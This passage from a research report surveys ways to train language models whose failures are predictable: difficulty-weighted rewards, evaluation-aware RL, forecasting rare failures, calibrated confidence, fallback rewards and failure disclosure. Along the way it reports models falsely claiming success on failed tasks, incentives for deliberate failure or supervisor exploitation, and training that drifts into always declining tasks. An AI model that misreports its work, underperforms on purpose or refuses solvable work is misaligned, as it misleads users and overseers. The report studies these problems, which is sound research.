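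Asking a model the same question again helps a user catch mistakes only if those mistakes vary. With the irrelevant passage, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often between attempts, while models with no reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often. Users can learn to expect a repeated mistake more easily once someone has noticed it. Until then, a user who asks twice to check may be reassured by getting the same answer.

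Agents may also need feedback to judge their own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. On τ-bench, where a simulated customer responds as the agent works, newer models were better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, where nobody responds, newer models were not clearly better, and some of the latest were worse. The two tests differ in many other ways, so the customer's responses may not explain the different results.

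### What greater capability has changed

Some of these obstacles have become smaller. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well when tools failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format, and the newer models' average confidence was much closer to their success rate. Hägele and colleagues found that on easy questions, a smaller share of the errors was random in larger Qwen3 models. Users also need carefully constructed prompts less often than they did with GPT-3, though *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that models' sensitivity to prompting has changed form. Results can now depend on the requested output format, the available tools and how the user divides a request between turns.

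Consistency has improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced. The most accurate agent in Princeton's results completed 80% of its tasks, but its confidence distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54). On the hardest questions, the share of the larger Qwen3 models' errors that was random stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy.

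Developers can remove some of the randomness by running a model several times and taking the most common answer. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced the random share of errors. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote of five independent attempts is right 84% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, the vote is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more consistently right or wrong on each question, so users can more easily learn which questions it gets wrong. But it multiplies the cost, and it can't be used for an action that takes effect on the first attempt, such as sending an email.

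Greater capability doesn't reduce the differences between users or speed up feedback. A developer can restore some of the conditions that make errors predictable by narrowing the product. For example, users of an airline agent with a fixed set of actions make similar requests, and customers complain when a booking is wrong. Its errors should therefore be easier to define and to learn than those of a general assistant built on the same model.

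## Attempts to train language models toward predictable failure

Narrowing a product limits what people can do with it. A developer who wants to keep an assistant general can instead try to change how the language model learns. Since 2025, several groups have tried to train models whose failures are predictable in some way, though often by an evaluator rather than a user.

### Human difficulty in the loss

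Zhou and colleagues made the proposal closest to users' needs in 2024, after finding that models failed on some easy questions and that people often accepted wrong answers. They suggested adding two goals to the training loss. One was higher difficulty concordance, meaning that errors fall more on the questions people find hard, and the other was fewer wrong answers that people mistake for right ones. They suspected that ordinary training works against both goals, because developers keep adding harder material and usually penalise answers that sound uncertain.

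They gave no formula, but a simple reward of this kind could pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and

−*v* × (1 + κ(1 − *d*))

for a wrong answer. Here *d* is the share of people who would fail the question, *v* is the chance that a person would accept this particular wrong answer, and κ sets the extra charge for failing on easy questions. If *w* is the size of the penalty, the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). The table uses invented values and κ = 4.

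| Question | *d* | *v* | Penalty if wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and errors are easy to spot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Easy, but errors are hard to spot | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.68 | 79% |
| Hard, but errors are easy to spot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Hard, and errors are hard to spot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 53% |

A right answer always gets the highest reward, so the model never gains by failing. Rewarding the concordance score directly would be riskier, because a model that gets every easy question right and half of the hard ones could raise its score by getting all the hard ones wrong.

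The developer would need a value of *d* for every training question, and such data are scarce. Park and colleagues collected Korean exam questions, 339 of which have published error rates, while recent experiments have used 15,000 to 20,000 training questions. The Spelling Bee records that Tuck and Verma used cover only one kind of task.

Values of *v* are harder to get because a model produces new wrong answers throughout training, and people can't judge them in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest training an AI supervisor on many human judgements. The model might then learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, for example by making errors that the supervisor wrongly predicts people will notice.

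Another possible penalty, based on the human generalization function, would grow with people's confidence that the model would get the question right. Vafa and colleagues have a dataset and a small model that predicts how people's beliefs change, but they used these only to compare finished models. The penalty would have to change during training because people's expectations depend on the answers they have seen. A limited literature search found no language model trained on this function or on difficulty concordance.

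### Training a system to be easy to evaluate

Researchers have made more progress when the predictor is a computer. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They compare their approach to a driving test, where an examiner watches a learner in a few situations and infers how she will drive elsewhere. Their system is trained to perform well and also to make the examiner's inference accurate:

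objective = average return − β × (average squared error of the evaluator's predictions)

The evaluator sees the results of five short test runs and predicts the return (the total reward the system collects) from any other starting point.

Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if the evaluator is fixed, raising β can't increase the return of the best solution. Their proof requires only that the objective be performance minus a weighted penalty, so it also applies to the parsimony penalty. If training finds the best model for each λ, a larger λ can't lower the task loss.

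Experiments with three simple video games confirmed the trade-off. With a fixed evaluator, a higher β made predictions more accurate but lowered returns. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that the system could move only towards situations that the evaluator already predicted well. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the system, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and prediction errors generally remained low.

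The results on three simulated robots were mostly favourable too. For a robot arm, the evaluator's average error was 13.9, compared with 35.3 for the best standard method applied to an ordinarily trained system. For a four-legged robot, a standard method did slightly better, with an error of 15.8 against the evaluator's 16.5. Returns were similar to those from ordinary training or slightly higher.

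A fixed evaluator is like a user with settled ideas about a system, and a learning evaluator is like a user who adapts. But the learning evaluator adjusted every time the system changed during training, which no user could do. The experiments did not involve people or language models.

### Forecasting the worst failures

Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the same idea to rare, severe failures, including those of language models. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred that trigger it.

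Their method starts from a forecasting technique that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025, and trains the model to suit it:

1. **Score each input's risk.** The score measures how close the model comes to failing, so it is informative even if nothing goes wrong. In the main experiment, the model has instructions never to reveal a secret password, and the score depends on the probability that its reply begins with that password.
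2. **Fit a line.** The forecaster takes the ten highest scores in a small "fit set" and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. **Extend the line.** If one input in 10 scores above 1 and one in 100 scores above 2, the line forecasts that one in 10,000 will score above 4.
4. **Measure the error.** The forecast is compared with the highest scores in a much larger set, which stands in for real use.
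5. **Train the model to reduce that error.** Risk scores change smoothly with the model's weights, so gradient descent works. The inputs are split at random into new small and large sets at every step, so the model can't simply fit one split.
6. **Block changes that raise risk.** A model could make its worst failures easier to forecast by failing more. A "mask" therefore passes on a score's influence only when that would lower the score.

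Another penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. The mask has a large effect. In one run without it, which also used the same split throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model because a better forecaster may not help. If the small set contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of input, its scores may carry little information about that kind. Their analysis splits the forecast's error roughly as follows:

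forecast − highest actual score ≈ noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds

The noise comes from which inputs happen to land in each set. Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to scores that don't follow one. The last term appears when the larger set contains a risky kind of input that the small set lacks. Training can reduce curvature and the last term, but it can't remove the noise.

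In both main experiments, the small set usually lacked the dangerous inputs by design. The second experiment used an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps.

| | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous inputs | 0.32% of prompts | 0.15% of layouts |
| Size of small and large sets | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Squared forecast error divided by, after forecast training | about 60 | 14 |
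| Same, after training only for lower risk or higher return | less than 6 | 15 |

A 60-fold drop in squared error means the typical error shrank about eightfold. On the grid, ordinary training for higher returns improved the forecast just as much. Forecast training did better only when both forecasts also received a simple statistical correction, with a 52-fold improvement compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

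In the password game, training also lowered the highest chance of revealing a password by about 40 orders of magnitude. This makes the 60-fold improvement harder to interpret, because compressing the risk scores into a narrower range shrinks forecast errors even if the scores fit the line no better. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this effect in a second version of the game, using a measure adjusted to remove gains from compression. Their main method improved the forecast by a factor of 185 before the adjustment and 0.2 after it, which means the forecast got worse by the adjusted measure. They treat this measure as a diagnostic because other adjustments would give different values.

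They also developed minimal-change training, which keeps the risk scores near their original values and limits changes in their spread. In the second password game, it improved the forecast by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the adjustment. This smaller gain is better evidence that training can make failures more predictable and not just less likely.

The gain on real prompts was similar. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The original forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Minimal-change training of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, with a median improvement factor of 3.3.

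In the first training runs on these prompts, the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour acted on the token that opens the model's hidden reasoning rather than on the start of its reply, and the replies collapsed. Training only for lower risk had the same result. The minimal-change runs applied the penalty at the start of the reply, and those models still answered ordinary prompts normally.

A forecast of this kind estimates how risky the worst of many inputs will be, but doesn't identify that input. An evaluator could use it to decide whether a model is safe to release, but even a perfect forecast would be of little use to someone about to type a question. The largest model trained in this work had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

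### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the reward to

*r* − (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

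Some rewards for honest confidence lack that second property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that honestly reported 50% confidence in a coin toss would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This reward would therefore make deliberate failure worthwhile, as would a parsimony penalty with too large a weight.

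Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, sometimes with one or both paragraphs missing. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
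| Same kind as in training | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | With confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It was less successful at showing which answers were wrong. The AUROC was 0.69, much better than chance, but the ordinarily trained model's probabilities for the words of its answers reached 0.72 on the same questions, despite being poorly calibrated. Users would therefore have a much better idea of how often the model is right, but would still struggle to pick out its errors.

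### Rewarding a safe fallback

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to take a fallback when they are likely to fail. Depending on the task, the model might decline to answer, undo its changes or hand the work to someone else. It earns 1 for a success, *c* for a fallback and 0 for an error, with *c* between 0 and 1. An attempt that has probability *p* of success earns *p* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*. The payoffs of the assembly-line game, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, correspond to *c* = 0.8.

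Standard training methods often fail with this reward. They sample several attempts at a task, compare each attempt's reward with the group's average, and make the above-average behaviour more likely. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and eight attempts produce one success, three fallbacks and four errors. The average reward is 0.275, so the fallbacks are above average and become more common. Eventually the model may stop attempting the task, and then it has no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues found that this happened in a maze with an easily reached safe square, at every *c* they tested of 0.3 or more.

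Their solution is to maximise

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm gives successes more weight when they are rare. The table shows how strongly each method encourages or discourages the behaviour in the example, leaving out a small smoothing term.

| Outcome | Attempts | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.725 | +0.575 |
| Fallback | 3 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
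| Error | 4 | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The new method slightly discourages fallbacks here, so the model keeps trying to answer, but it also makes the model less decisive. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the model is right in half of its attempts at a question, but can't tell which attempts are right. The original reward is highest when the model always falls back, while the new formula is highest when it answers 40% of the time. A user who asks twice may therefore get one answer and one refusal.

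Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction that set the level of caution, from always attempting an answer (*c* = 0) to avoiding guesses (*c* = 0.8). They compared these models with models that were trained by Damani and colleagues' method and made to decline whenever their stated confidence fell below a threshold. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the models trained with the fallback reward generally gave more right answers at the same or a lower error rate.

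The largest change was on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of the problems incorrectly when told to always try, but 8.9% at the most cautious setting. Its success rate fell by just 3.1 percentage points.

These figures imply that at most 20.9% of its answers were right at the boldest setting. At the most cautious setting, it solved at most 17.8% of the problems, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. With the assembly-line payoffs, a user who accepted every answer would lose about 12 cents per problem at the boldest setting and at least 0.7 cents at the most cautious. She would be far better off than before but would still need to check the answers.

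Abstention can make part of a hidden error region visible. When a model declines a question it would have got wrong, the user finds out at once, even if she couldn't have spotted the error herself. This gives her some of the prompt feedback that chatbot users usually lack, though any errors the model doesn't catch remain hidden. If the declined questions have something in common, she may also learn to recognise them in advance, without first suffering the consequences of wrong answers. Success and error rates can't show whether such a pattern exists.

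The caution carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine, geography and other fields, the score for declining the right questions rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. The fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board. With no reward for the fallback, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, often by gambling near the end. At *c* = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that playing safely kept the model in positions it could still win from. They did not test coding agents or long tasks, where a suitable fallback may be harder to define.

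### Admitting failure after an attempt

A model that has failed at a task can still warn the user by admitting it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this habit, which it calls failure disclosure, survives training that rewards only success. The models had to combine four numbers to reach a target. Most first learned from examples to admit their failures, then went through reinforcement learning that did not directly reward admissions.

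Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but reported between 26% and 90% of their failures.

Even rounding errors could change disclosure substantially. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and colleagues changed only how the hardware divided each batch of training examples, which leaves the mathematics of training the same. Across six such configurations, disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of problems solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. When they repeated a run with the same configuration, they got exactly the same result.

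Suppose two versions of a model each solve 40 out of 100 problems and never apologise for a right answer, but one has the highest of those disclosure rates and the other has the lowest. The difference would matter a great deal to users, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss it.

| Disclosure rate | Failures admitted | Failures not admitted | Share right when the model admits nothing |
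|---|---|---|---|
| 0.848 | 51 | 9 | 81% |
| 0.186 | 11 | 49 | 45% |

A user of the first version could reasonably learn to trust any answer that came without an admission. If the developer then released the retrained second version, that rule would be wrong more often than right, even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

To test whether the problem was specific to admitting failure, Feng and colleagues taught models to say "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to say it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. They then added an explicit rule that the model should use the phrase if the prompt ended with one marker and omit it if the prompt ended with another. All 20 models followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. The rule made the use of a harmless phrase consistent, but a rule for admitting failure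 would be harder to follow, because the model would first have to recognise that it had failed.

Directly rewarding a model for admitting failure can make admissions more common, but only while the model still sometimes makes them during training. Feng and colleagues instead penalized the model for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the standard deviation of disclosure between runs from 0.189 to 0.089. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and the share of failures that the model falsely reported as successes fell from 27% to 14%.

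On a second task, finding shortest paths, the penalty lowered the share of problems the smaller model solved by about eight percentage points. The larger model solved about seven points more with the penalty, though Feng and colleagues don't conclude that the loss disappears with size. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread, so the instability isn't universal.

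### Who can predict what

| Training goal | Who makes the prediction | What they can predict | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty concordance or the human generalization function (proposed only) | The user | Which questions the model will get wrong | Before asking |
| Evaluation-aware reinforcement learning | A trained evaluator | The system's return from a given starting point | After a few short tests |
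| Forecast training | An evaluator using a formula | How high the worst risk will be among many inputs | Before release |
| Calibrated confidence | The user, from the model's stated confidence | How likely an answer is to be right | With the answer |
| Safe fallback | The user, from the model's refusal | That an attempt would probably have failed | After asking |
| Stable failure disclosure | The user, from the model's admission | That an attempt has failed | After the attempt |

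None of the training experiments described here measured whether people could predict the trained models' failures, so the entries for users show what information each method could give them, not how well they would use it. Only the untested proposals in the first row are meant to help a user decide whether to ask the model at all.
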